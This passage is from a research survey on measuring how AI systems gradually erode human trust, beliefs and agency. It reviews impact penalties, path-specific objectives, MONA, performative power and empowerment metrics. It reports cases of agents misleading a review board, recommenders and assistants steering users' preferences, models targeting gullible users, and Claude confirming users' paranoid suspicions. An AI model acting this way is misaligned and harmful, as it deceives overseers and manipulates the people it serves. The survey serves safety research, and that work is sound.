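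Jedlička (2026) makes a more fundamental criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice changes, organise against them and sometimes reverse them. When citizens in her account resist surveillance, however, governments respond with more of it. Jedlička's point makes a smooth slide into collapse less likely, but he still expects serious conflict over AI and thinks that anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

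He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gives a more detailed reason why resistance might fail. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes and labour have a reason to educate and listen to them, while governments that live off oil revenue can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, every government could end up in that position.

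Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove this limit, because a harmful idea would no longer need healthy human communities to survive.

People might try to protect themselves in one area by using their power in another, for example by having the state redistribute the profits from AI. But this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that kept human workers would meanwhile lose business to those that replaced them with AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

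The early stages might look harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that people will probably have to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. In these teams, a person still approves each decision, so an impact measure applied to the assistant might detect only a series of drafts that the person freely accepted.

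*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes what may be the strongest objection, which is that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run things better and give people more effective control over their situation. Another objection in the post is that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems. Two states in an arms race could each have a brilliant and faithful AI diplomat and still fail to stop the race. He was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

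The objection is right that losing direct control does not always harm the people concerned, since a patient who trusts a good surgeon is better off. Its claim that people can deal with problems as they emerge is less convincing. That approach works for unemployment, which people notice, but not for a slow decline in their ability to tell when their institutions are misleading them.

### Comparing with the day of launch

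A fixed starting baseline compares every later state with the state on the day the agent began work. The comparison never resets, so slow changes add up. In the health agency example, this baseline would register the full 40-point fall.

The measure would also count changes that other people cause, which is why Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized this way would resist all change. Suppose the agent has behaved perfectly, and journalists reveal that the agency hid a contaminated batch of vaccine. Trust rightly falls from 80% to 30%. The deviation is now 50 percentage points, and the agent can reduce its penalty by persuading people that the journalists are wrong.

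Comparing the actual world with one in which nobody launched the agent would separate the agent's influence from the journalists'. But somebody has to estimate what that other world would be like, perhaps years later. Suppose trust also rises or falls by about one point a week for unrelated reasons. After n weeks, these random movements typically add up to √n points, while the agent's steady effect adds up to 0.1n points. The agent's effect becomes twice as large as the random movement only after 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, by which time the agent has halved the public's trust.

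If another company would likely have released an assistant with the same slant, that replacement could also hide the agent's effect, as with the energy manager.

### One budget for every copy

Designers could instead give all the copies one shared budget, such as 100,000 changed minds a year on any one subject. The 1.2 million minds changed by the slant would be twelve times that limit, even though no single conversation stood out.

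Detecting this harm would require measuring the combined effect of these influences. A company could keep a random group of users away from the assistant and compare their beliefs with everyone else's. If about half of people hold a belief, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 4 million people in each group. A company with 1.2 billion users could run a comparison that large, but an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would be too imprecise, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Even the large comparison would underestimate the effect if users passed on what the assistant told them to people in the other group.

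The budget would also forbid much useful work. An accurate health warning that changed the minds of 1% of users would change 12 million minds, or 120 times the limit. If the copies had already used up the budget on minor matters, they could not issue an urgent warning. Counting only the *net* change would leave more room, but the assistant could then push 600,000 people towards a belief and another 600,000 away from it, dividing the country further without using any of the budget.

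A budget for one company's copies doesn't cover any other company's, so ten companies that each stayed within the limit could together change a million minds. A government or an international body would have to set a budget that covers them all. Kasirzadeh suggests something similar for monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks.

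Even a shared budget for beliefs would miss much of the harm Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a government can stop needing its citizens without anyone's beliefs changing. They also propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that people create. They consider limits on AI's role too, but expect these to be mainly temporary measures. The more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that accept one may fall behind those that don't.

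### Low impact in a changing world

Turner's reasons for pessimism about impact measures included a question from Christiano, who asked what "low impact" would mean if people want AI to help them through a complicated and rapidly changing period. Christiano wanted such systems to help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build better AI, all of which would change the world a great deal. He doubted that terrible outcomes would have more impact, in any objective sense, than good ones.

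The hardest part of detecting a slow loss of trust and judgement may be telling it apart from beneficial change. Ten years of rapid change might leave a country looking very different, whether it had learned to govern AI well or had lost control of it. A measure that compares the country with a fixed baseline could give both outcomes the same score. A measure could distinguish them by checking whether people could still find and correct mistakes, but its designers would first have to decide that this ability was worth protecting.

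Christiano did see a use for low impact if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and mainly feared doing so by accident. He thought that situation unlikely, though someone very pessimistic about the alternatives might still consider it the best hope. Even then, people would presumably keep consulting assistants every day, so designers would still have to add up the effects of all those conversations.

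## Penalising influence on beliefs and preferences directly

Penalties on changes of state and on the agent's own power deal with beliefs only indirectly. Designers could instead estimate what people believe or want, predict how the agent will change it, and subtract that change from the agent's reward. The agent would then be penalised for changing a review board's opinion of a laboratory, even if the change moved no objects and gave the agent no new abilities.

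### The distance between two beliefs

Such a penalty needs a number for how far a belief has moved. A common choice is relative entropy, which compares two sets of probabilities. If someone gives a claim probability q before a conversation and p afterwards, the change in bits is:

D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a town's water is safe and a resident is undecided about whether it is, so q is 0.5. If an accurate report raises her confidence that it is safe to 90%, D is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.53 bits. If a lie lowers her confidence to 10%, the two terms swap places and D is again 0.53 bits. The formula doesn't depend on whether the water is safe, so teaching and deceiving get the same penalty.

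Correcting the lie, which moves the deceived resident's belief from 10% to 90%, incurs a penalty of 2.54 bits, nearly five times the penalty for deceiving her. An agent with this penalty would have more reason to leave her mistaken than it had to avoid misleading her.

A different measure of distance wouldn't help, because any measure that treats "yes" and "no" alike gives the same score to a shift in belief from 50% to 90% as to one from 50% to 10%. Designers need more information, such as what the person would have believed without the agent, or how the agent benefits from changing the belief.

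### Comparing users with a random feed

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show people, and their tastes change with what they watch. Training the system to maximise long-term engagement rewards it for making those tastes easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising changes in taste caused by the system that differ from those designers consider safe.

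Their method starts with records of what past users saw and chose, and an assumed rule for how people's preferences determine their choices. A neural network learns from these to infer users' preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them, before anyone has used it. The designers then compare the predicted preferences with two references. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The distance is:

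D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ describes the item the user chooses at step t, uₜ describes her preferences under the new recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes her preferences under the reference. The product x · u is the item's value to someone with those preferences. As an invented example, suppose a user values a video about a militia at 8 after months of recommendations, but would have valued it at 1 after a random feed. The video then adds 7 to the distance. Gardening videos add nothing if she would have come to like them just as much either way.

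Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by shifting people towards those tastes. They trained the penalised recommender to choose items with a high value under all three sets of preferences, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
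|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender kept users engaged with items that would originally have had slightly negative value to them. The penalty reduced engagement by 30% but raised the total of the three values from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the researchers had trained the penalised recommender to maximise that total.

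In the first tests, the researchers knew exactly how their simulated users' preferences changed, which no company knows about real people. When they trained the penalised recommender on the neural network's predictions instead, its true total was still 15.52. However, the network overestimated the total for an unpenalised recommender, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but overestimating an unpenalised recommender is worrying. A very persuasive agent may use methods that no past user encountered, and records of past users would then be a poor guide to the effects of those methods.

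The natural shift may also not be a good one. If a rumour about a vaccine is spreading, people may come to believe it without the agent's help, and an agent that corrects the rumour departs from the reference. A random feed draws on whatever content exists, so in a country full of propaganda, the natural shift is towards the propaganda. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a random feed, because a stream of random sentences is not a neutral conversation.

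### Removing the reward for persuasion

An alternative is to let the agent change opinions but make sure it gains nothing by doing so. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately changing it, and suggest political beliefs as an example.

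They analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, which draws an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. For an agent that writes safety summaries for a review board, a simple version has two routes:

action → board's opinion → reward

action → everything else → reward

If a chain of arrows runs from the action through the board's opinion to the reward, the agent may benefit from controlling that opinion. This possible benefit is called an instrumental control incentive. The method removes it by training the agent on the reward it would have received if the opinion had developed as it would after a default action:

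U(a) = reward(everything else after a, opinion after ā)

Here a is the action under consideration and ā is the default, such as submitting nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that approval gives the agent a reward of 10. The board is 30% likely to approve with no summary, 80% likely after a misleading one and 20% likely after an honest one. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 8 from misleading the board and 2 from being honest. If the expected reward is calculated with the board's opinion held at its default, both summaries give 3, so the agent has no reason to mislead.

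Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A robot trained as if the person's position could not change takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, this second robot takes the short path. Similarly, an agent trained not to create false beliefs may still take advantage of people who already hold them.

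The agent may also deceive people by accident. Suppose the misleading summary is shorter, and saving time earns the agent 0.1. The agent now earns 3.1 for the misleading summary and 3 for the honest one, so it writes the misleading one even though it gains nothing from the board's mistake. The board's false belief is then a side effect, which is the problem impact measures were supposed to solve.

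The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested an unstable case by simulating users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. The preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

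Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions. In the experiments where AI moved opinions by 13 points, the researchers had told the models to persuade. The results don't refute this suggestion because they don't measure how much an assistant changes people's minds by accident.

This method saves designers considerable work because they don't have to decide which opinions are correct, but they still need to decide which parts of the world are delicate, draw the diagram, and estimate people's beliefs under the default action. Experiments alone generally can't identify the effects beyond a single step, because they would have to let the agent's action change the world while keeping people's opinions as they would have been without it. Designers must therefore use a simulation or make further assumptions.

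A larger difficulty is that some jobs consist of changing what people think. If a teacher's reward comes entirely from what her pupils learn, removing the reward that comes through their beliefs leaves her nothing to maximise. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the test for a control incentive identifies both honest and manipulative influence. An agent can earn people's trust by behaving well where they can see it, or by interfering with what they see. The paper proposes telling these apart by asking whether the agent would still gain from controlling what people observe if its real conduct no longer affected their observations.

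That distinction is clear for an agent that runs a power station and also controls the gauges, but less clear for an adviser that acts mostly by sending messages. Deciding which route to cut would require judging which messages inform people and which mislead them.

A related method, *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an agent only on its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's approval. The paper uses the same kind of diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It therefore has no incentive to win over a board today to get a licence next month. It still has a control incentive over the approval it receives now, so it could gain by flattering the overseer.

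### How far a platform could steer its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a company's ability to change people, whether or not it uses that ability. They define performative power as:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some fact about user u, such as how long she watches extreme videos, and z_f(u) is the same fact if the company takes action f. The distance between them measures how much the action changes her. P is the largest average change the company could cause by any available action.

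Nobody can try every action, but measuring the effect of one gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per appearance, a 21% increase on the second position's average of about 0.023. Since the search company could swap the two advertisements for everyone, its power is at least 0.0048. This assumes that the advertisements one person sees don't affect another person's clicks, which would be a poor assumption for rumours.

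This method requires much less knowledge than the other two. Investigators need a good experiment, or a natural event that works like one, and they must choose what to measure. They don't need a model of users' minds, a causal diagram or any information about the company's goals. The later *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can use the measure to ask what a platform could do or to estimate the effect of what it has done.

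Hardt and colleagues also prove that a company with little performative power can gain little by steering people. Steering can improve its predictions by at most 4LP compared with learning from existing data, where P is its performative power and L is how sensitive its prediction error is to changes in users' data. In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power when it can treat each user differently. Competition between two companies with interchangeable services can reduce their power to zero, but if companies coordinate, they can regain a monopoly's power. A similar problem might arise if many competing assistants used the same underlying model.

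Performative power can't serve as the penalty in an agent's reward because it describes all the actions available to the agent rather than the one it is about to take, so it is the same whether the agent then tells the truth or lies. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm, and recommend using the measure to identify markets that need investigation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly rates how strongly a predictive model changes its surroundings separately from how severe those changes are.

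The average can also be tiny when the effect on a few important people is large. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, including the five members of a review board, and could completely change the minds of those five but nobody else. If each complete change counts as 1, P is 0.0000005. An investigator who measured the board separately would find a P of 1, but would first have to know that the board was important.

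### Whose judgement should count

When an agent changes what someone wants, that person may judge its behaviour differently afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this by writing the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is everything about the person's state of mind that affects their evaluation. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

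Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it converts him, and from then on he rates it at +100. An agent that adds up his ratings as they occur will have a positive total by the third exposure. No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob, so the agent's designers have to choose whose judgement to use. The paper compares eight choices.

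| Whose judgement the agent serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent benefits from making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The agent may stop people from changing their minds |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them become wiser than that, and may still gain by influencing them |
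| The person at each moment, provided the agent doesn't change how their mind develops | The agent may be able to do very little |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait and other quick forms of influence still pay |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers must judge which version is right |
| Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

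Carroll and colleagues concluded that every choice either permits undesirable influence or makes the agent far too cautious. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they prove that these failures are possible but not that they are common. They also point out that people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to populations, where social networks and changing circumstances also affect which values an AI follows.

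The last choice in the table is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of the person, including every version the agent could create, would consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing. A more persuasive agent could create more versions, and each new one may object to something, so the rule would tend to leave the most persuasive agents with the fewest useful things to do.

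Carroll and colleagues also found that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its mathematical structure, can make the same influence seem desirable. A student may dislike a difficult subject until a teacher persuades him to study it, and later be glad she did. His ratings could follow the same pattern as Bob's. A value-agnostic measure that uses only this pattern can't permit the teacher's influence while blocking the conspiracy theories.

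### What counts as manipulation

Designers could try to penalise only manipulation, but researchers disagree about how to define it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) identifies four possible criteria: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

An incentive to influence people is too broad a test for manipulation, because a good doctor also benefits when patients follow her advice. Intent is a narrower test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's reasons for choosing its behaviour from whether the best behaviour would benefit from controlling something. An agent might benefit from a false belief without having intended to produce it.

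*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argues that considering intent helps to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation, which matters for a law that prohibits manipulative techniques used "purposefully". Incidental manipulation is just as important for preventing catastrophes, because an AI can mislead a population without intending to. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways to attribute intent to an AI, such as looking at what its designers or users wanted. Another option is to ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. That seems the most useful approach for catastrophes, though it again requires someone to forecast how people will respond.

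Many philosophers treat manipulation as hidden influence, but Franklin and his co-authors object that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when the victim knows what is happening. Still, secrecy seems to matter. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to steer people towards a hidden goal on eight topics. Showing people notices about the manipulation during the conversation reduced the change in their beliefs by 78%, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The notices didn't affect how confident people were in their final beliefs.

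This is a large effect, and warning people may be easier than calculating the right penalty. But the notices have to come from something that can recognise manipulation, and a smaller change in belief is an improvement only if the advice was bad. A false notice on an honest doctor's advice might make patients less likely to believe her.

Recognising manipulation from the words alone may not be enough. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compared the prompts used by existing automated detectors with how far people's beliefs had moved, and found no correlation. Measuring that movement directly requires deciding what counts as a change. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when someone crosses from one side of 50 to the other on a 100-point scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but one from 5 to 49 does not.

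*Who's in Charge?* searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that risked distorting people's view of reality, leading them to value judgements that were not really their own, or making them act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Even a low rate could mean many cases on a popular service.

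### Accuracy and later endorsement

Without a full account of human values, designers could still use a thinner standard, such as whether people's beliefs become more accurate. A simple score is:

accuracy gain = log₂(probability given to the truth afterwards / probability given to it before)

If the town's water is safe, moving the undecided resident to 90% confidence that it is safe gains 0.85 bits, and moving her to 10% loses 2.32 bits. Unlike relative entropy, this measure distinguishes teaching from deception. Calculating it requires knowing whether the water is safe, but it doesn't require a theory of what people should want.

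True but misleading statements are a problem for this standard. Suppose the safety summary accurately describes 38 tests the laboratory passed and omits two it failed. The board's confidence in each of the 38 results rises from 80% to 99%, a gain of 0.31 bits each, or 11.7 in total. But the laboratory is dangerous, and the board's confidence that it is safe rises from 50% to 90%, a loss of 2.32 bits. The board's beliefs have become 9.4 bits more accurate overall, even though it is about to make a terrible decision because it wrongly believes the laboratory is safe.

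Scoring only the question of safety would solve this, but someone would already have to know the right answer.

A designer could avoid needing the answer by comparing the board's belief with what it would have been if the board had read and understood everything the agent knew. Suppose the full records would leave the board 20% confident that the laboratory is safe. A summary that leaves it 90% confident has a relative entropy of 1.65 bits from that informed belief, while an honest summary that leaves it at 20% has a relative entropy of zero. Saying nothing leaves the board at 50%, which is 0.32 bits away, so the agent also has a reason to report the failed tests. Relative entropy becomes useful here because it is measured from an informed belief instead of the board's previous one.

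This standard would handle many cases of deception without a full theory of values. But it requires the agent to predict how people would respond to evidence they will never read, and the agent can pass by not finding things out. An agent that never looked for the two failed tests, for example, would have nothing to disclose. The standard also wouldn't help when the agent is sincerely wrong.

Preferences are harder to handle than beliefs because they have no obvious equivalent of accuracy. One standard is whether the person later endorses the change, but manipulation can produce the endorsement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she will be more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly and is truly content,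 though her earlier self would have been horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that checking whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't show whether it respects their choices or shapes what they want.

Asking the earlier Alice instead would protect her from the assistant, but it would also prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending on what caused them. A change that follows careful thought about all the information deserves more weight than one that results from inattention. Designers could tell Alice what the assistant had done and ask whether she still approved. That is a better test than her satisfaction alone, but it could fail if the assistant had also taught her to distrust anyone who criticised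 it.

Requiring people to approve of the influence both before and after it happens would rule out Alice's assistant and Bob's conspiracy theories, but not a message that tells people what they already want to hear. Men in Rwanda who already wanted to attack their neighbours, and who learned from propaganda that they would go unpunished, might have approved of its effect on them both before and after. The propaganda could pass every one of these tests because they cover only the people it persuaded, not the people those men killed. To penalise it, a measure would also have to count what the victims lost, for example by estimating what they can still do.

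## Measuring what the affected people can still do

To penalize losses in human ability, designers would estimate what each affected person can attain after the agent acts and compare it with what that person could have attained if the agent had done nothing. This penalty would count the people killed in the Rwandan genocide, who lost every ability they had, whatever their killers thought of the propaganda. It would also count a trauma that affects only people, which AUP misses.

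### Penalising only losses

The simplest version copies AUP and penalises any change in what people can attain. Rohin Shah objected that such an AI would never help anyone do anything. If a patient can't reach her medicine, an agent that brings it to her raises what she can attain from 0 to 1, and gets the same penalty as an agent that takes medicine away from a patient who has it. Turner replied that people's approval would distinguish the two cases, but approval again works only for harms people notice.

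A more direct repair is to ignore gains:

Penalty(a) = Σ max(Vₕ(ā) − Vₕ(a), 0)

Vₕ(a) is what person h can attain after the agent takes action a, ā is doing nothing, and the sum covers everyone affected. The agent now receives no penalty for bringing the medicine and a penalty of 1 for taking it away. Each person has a separate term in the sum, so a gain for one can't cancel a loss for another.

Measuring what residents can still do improves on several earlier results. Relative reachability, for example, penalized permanently teaching a town about water tests as much as permanently deceiving it. This measure gives the lesson no penalty, because residents who understand the tests can do more than before.

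Measuring what the affected people can still do also handles the review board example better than AUP, which gave the misleading and honest reports the same penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board is 50% likely to license the dangerous laboratory if the agent says nothing. The licence would benefit the laboratory's owner by 1 and harm each of 1,000 neighbours by 0.01. A misleading report that makes approval certain then harms the neighbours by 5 in total, while an honest report that makes refusal certain harms the owner by 0.5.

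The honest report still gets a small penalty, as would almost any useful act that disappoints somebody.

### The patient and the two doors

The result depends on how we define what a person *can* attain. In a second invented example, a patient faces two doors. One leads to medicine worth 1 to her and the other to an empty room, and she has time to open only one. She knows the medicine is on the left. An agent tells her that somebody has moved it to the right, and she believes it.

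A designer could define her ability by the best action open to her:

V_ideal = max over a of value(a)

The left door still leads to the medicine, so this stays at 1. The alternative is to use the actions she will in fact take:

V_actual = Σ P(she does a) × value(a)

This falls from 1 to 0, because she will open the wrong door.

| What the patient believes | Ability of an ideal chooser | Ability of the actual patient |
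|---|---|---|
| The medicine is on the left, as it is | 1 | 1 |
| It could be behind either door | 1 | 0.5 |
| The medicine is on the right | 1 | 0 |

Only the second measure detects the lie. If the patient starts with no idea, telling her the truth raises her ability to 1 and lying lowers it to 0, so the measure also distinguishes teaching from deception. It doesn't change when she has false beliefs that affect nothing she might want to do, such as a mistake about when the doors were last painted.

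Turner came to a similar view of power. He connects it with opportunities that are easy for someone of roughly human intelligence to notice and use. He suggests asking how well a human-level learner would do, on average over many goals, given everything it has observed so far, rather than how well the best possible plan would work. For example, anyone could in principle open a locked safe by entering the right six digits, but a person who doesn't know the code has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, and so has very little power over the safe.

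The patient's observations include the lie, so a learner in her position would also choose the wrong door. But a measure based on a typical learner can underestimate the harm to a particular person. If nine people in ten would see through a message, such a measure would give a penalty of about 0.1 even when the agent sends the message to someone certain to believe it. The models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to target such users.

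While the ideal measure requires only a plan of the building, the actual measure requires a model of what the patient believes, how she reasons and whom she trusts. Any error in that model causes an error in the penalty.

It also gives little protection to people whom someone else has already deceived. If the patient was going to open the wrong door anyway, her ability is already 0, so the agent can repeat the lie without penalty. The agent also has no reason to correct her, because the formula doesn't count gains. Many people in a country full of propaganda would be in this position.

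### Counting the goals a person can reach

The example assumed that the patient wants medicine. Some researchers try to avoid guessing what people want by measuring how much control they have over their surroundings. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assistant that increases a person's empowerment, which measures how strongly their actions can determine outcomes. The paper demonstrated a faster approximation of empowerment with people doing a simulated remote-control task. But the lie doesn't change where each door leads, so the patient has one bit of empowerment with or without it.

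Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person can reach given how she is likely to behave:

Wₕ = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that person h would reach goal g if she had that goal, and the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ, set at 2, gives more weight to reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes of its own, she can reach any of the four outcomes with probability 0.5, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero bits.

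The robot models people as acting partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation, with fixed beliefs about what others will do. It assumes people prepare for the worst thing it hasn't promised to avoid. This gives the robot a reason to make promises, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives nearly the same formula from a list of axioms and lets designers supply the model of human behaviour. People's behaviour in that model can depend on what the robot has already done, so the model can include the effect of a lie.

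In the two-door example, suppose the patient might want the medicine, the empty room or to stay where she is. She can always stay, and if she wants either of the others, she has a 90% chance of opening the door she thinks is the right one. If she knows the truth, her power is log₂(1 + 0.9² + 0.9²), or 1.39 bits. It is 0.58 bits if she is guessing and 0.03 bits if she believes the lie and has the doors reversed. The lie therefore reduces her power by 1.36 bits, and calculating this doesn't require knowing that she wants the medicine.

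The formula can also register a person's loss of judgement when nobody has lied. Someone with too many options makes more mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number is about:

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

β measures how reliably the person picks the option she wants. With β and ζ both at 2, her power is highest with about six options, at 1.09 bits. With a hundred options, it falls to −1.05 bits, lower than if she had no choice at all. An agent that gave an official a hundred proposals would therefore reduce his measured power, even if it described every one accurately.

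However, V(g) is the chance that someone would reach a goal *if* she had it, so an agent can change what people want without changing V(g). Alice, whose assistant talked her out of caring about her health, could still eat well if she wanted to, so her measured power might be the same as before.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can make a robot helpful, but this robot had no way to tell the person anything, true or false. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

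Both papers predict that a robot maximising human power might deceive people about one another. In the earlier example of a bank run, all 100 customers lose their ability to rely on the bank once they expect others to withdraw. The robot might therefore tell them that no one will withdraw, even if it knows that one customer is about to. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since the robot would deceive people only when doing so increased their total power. They suggest penalising the difference between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts they will do. This would discourage the lie about the bank, but not a lie about whether a laboratory is safe.

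They also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking". If a penalty used such a model, the model might overestimate how well people see through false claims, and the penalty for making them would then be too small.

### When helping one person leaves another with less control

A measure of human ability must also include people outside the conversation, such as the laboratory's neighbours. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to such people when an assistant serves only its user. They generated 400 gridworlds of 25 squares, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes that could block the way. They compared the bystander's control over the next three steps with the control she would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

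One kind of assistant tried to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of gridworlds in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
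| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants' objectives did not reward harming the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze her so often because it treated her movements as noise. In one layout she started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her would not help the user.

Measures based on reachable states can miss this kind of loss, because a state may remain reachable through someone else's actions even though the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference.

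Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts in which the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's control, this assistant increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Penalising only reductions in the bystander's empowerment would protect the bystander more strictly, but could stop the assistant from doing much, because using anything scarce leaves less for others.

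Their version of empowerment is less suitable for detecting lies. It measures how much information a person's actual choices carry about what follows. A patient who wants only the medicine and knows it is behind the left door always opens that door, so her choice carries zero bits. If an agent deceives her, she always opens the right door, and her choice still carries zero bits. If she picks a door at random, her choice carries one bit, so telling her the truth would reduce her control by this measure.

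### Lost judgement in real conversations

Gridworlds cannot show how people respond to an assistant they consult about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* analyzes 1.5 million conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

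The researchers estimated how often a conversation had severe *potential* for harm, with separate estimates for beliefs, value judgements and actions. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| What the assistant might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
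|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health showed at least moderate potential, but under 1% of those about software did. The researchers calculate that at the rate of severe potential found for beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

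Claude rarely invented falsehoods in these cases. More often it agreed with what users already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and they came back for more confirmation. A penalty on the size of a belief change might be small here, since the user already largely held the belief. A measure of ability would change more if the extra confidence led the user to act, as when some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

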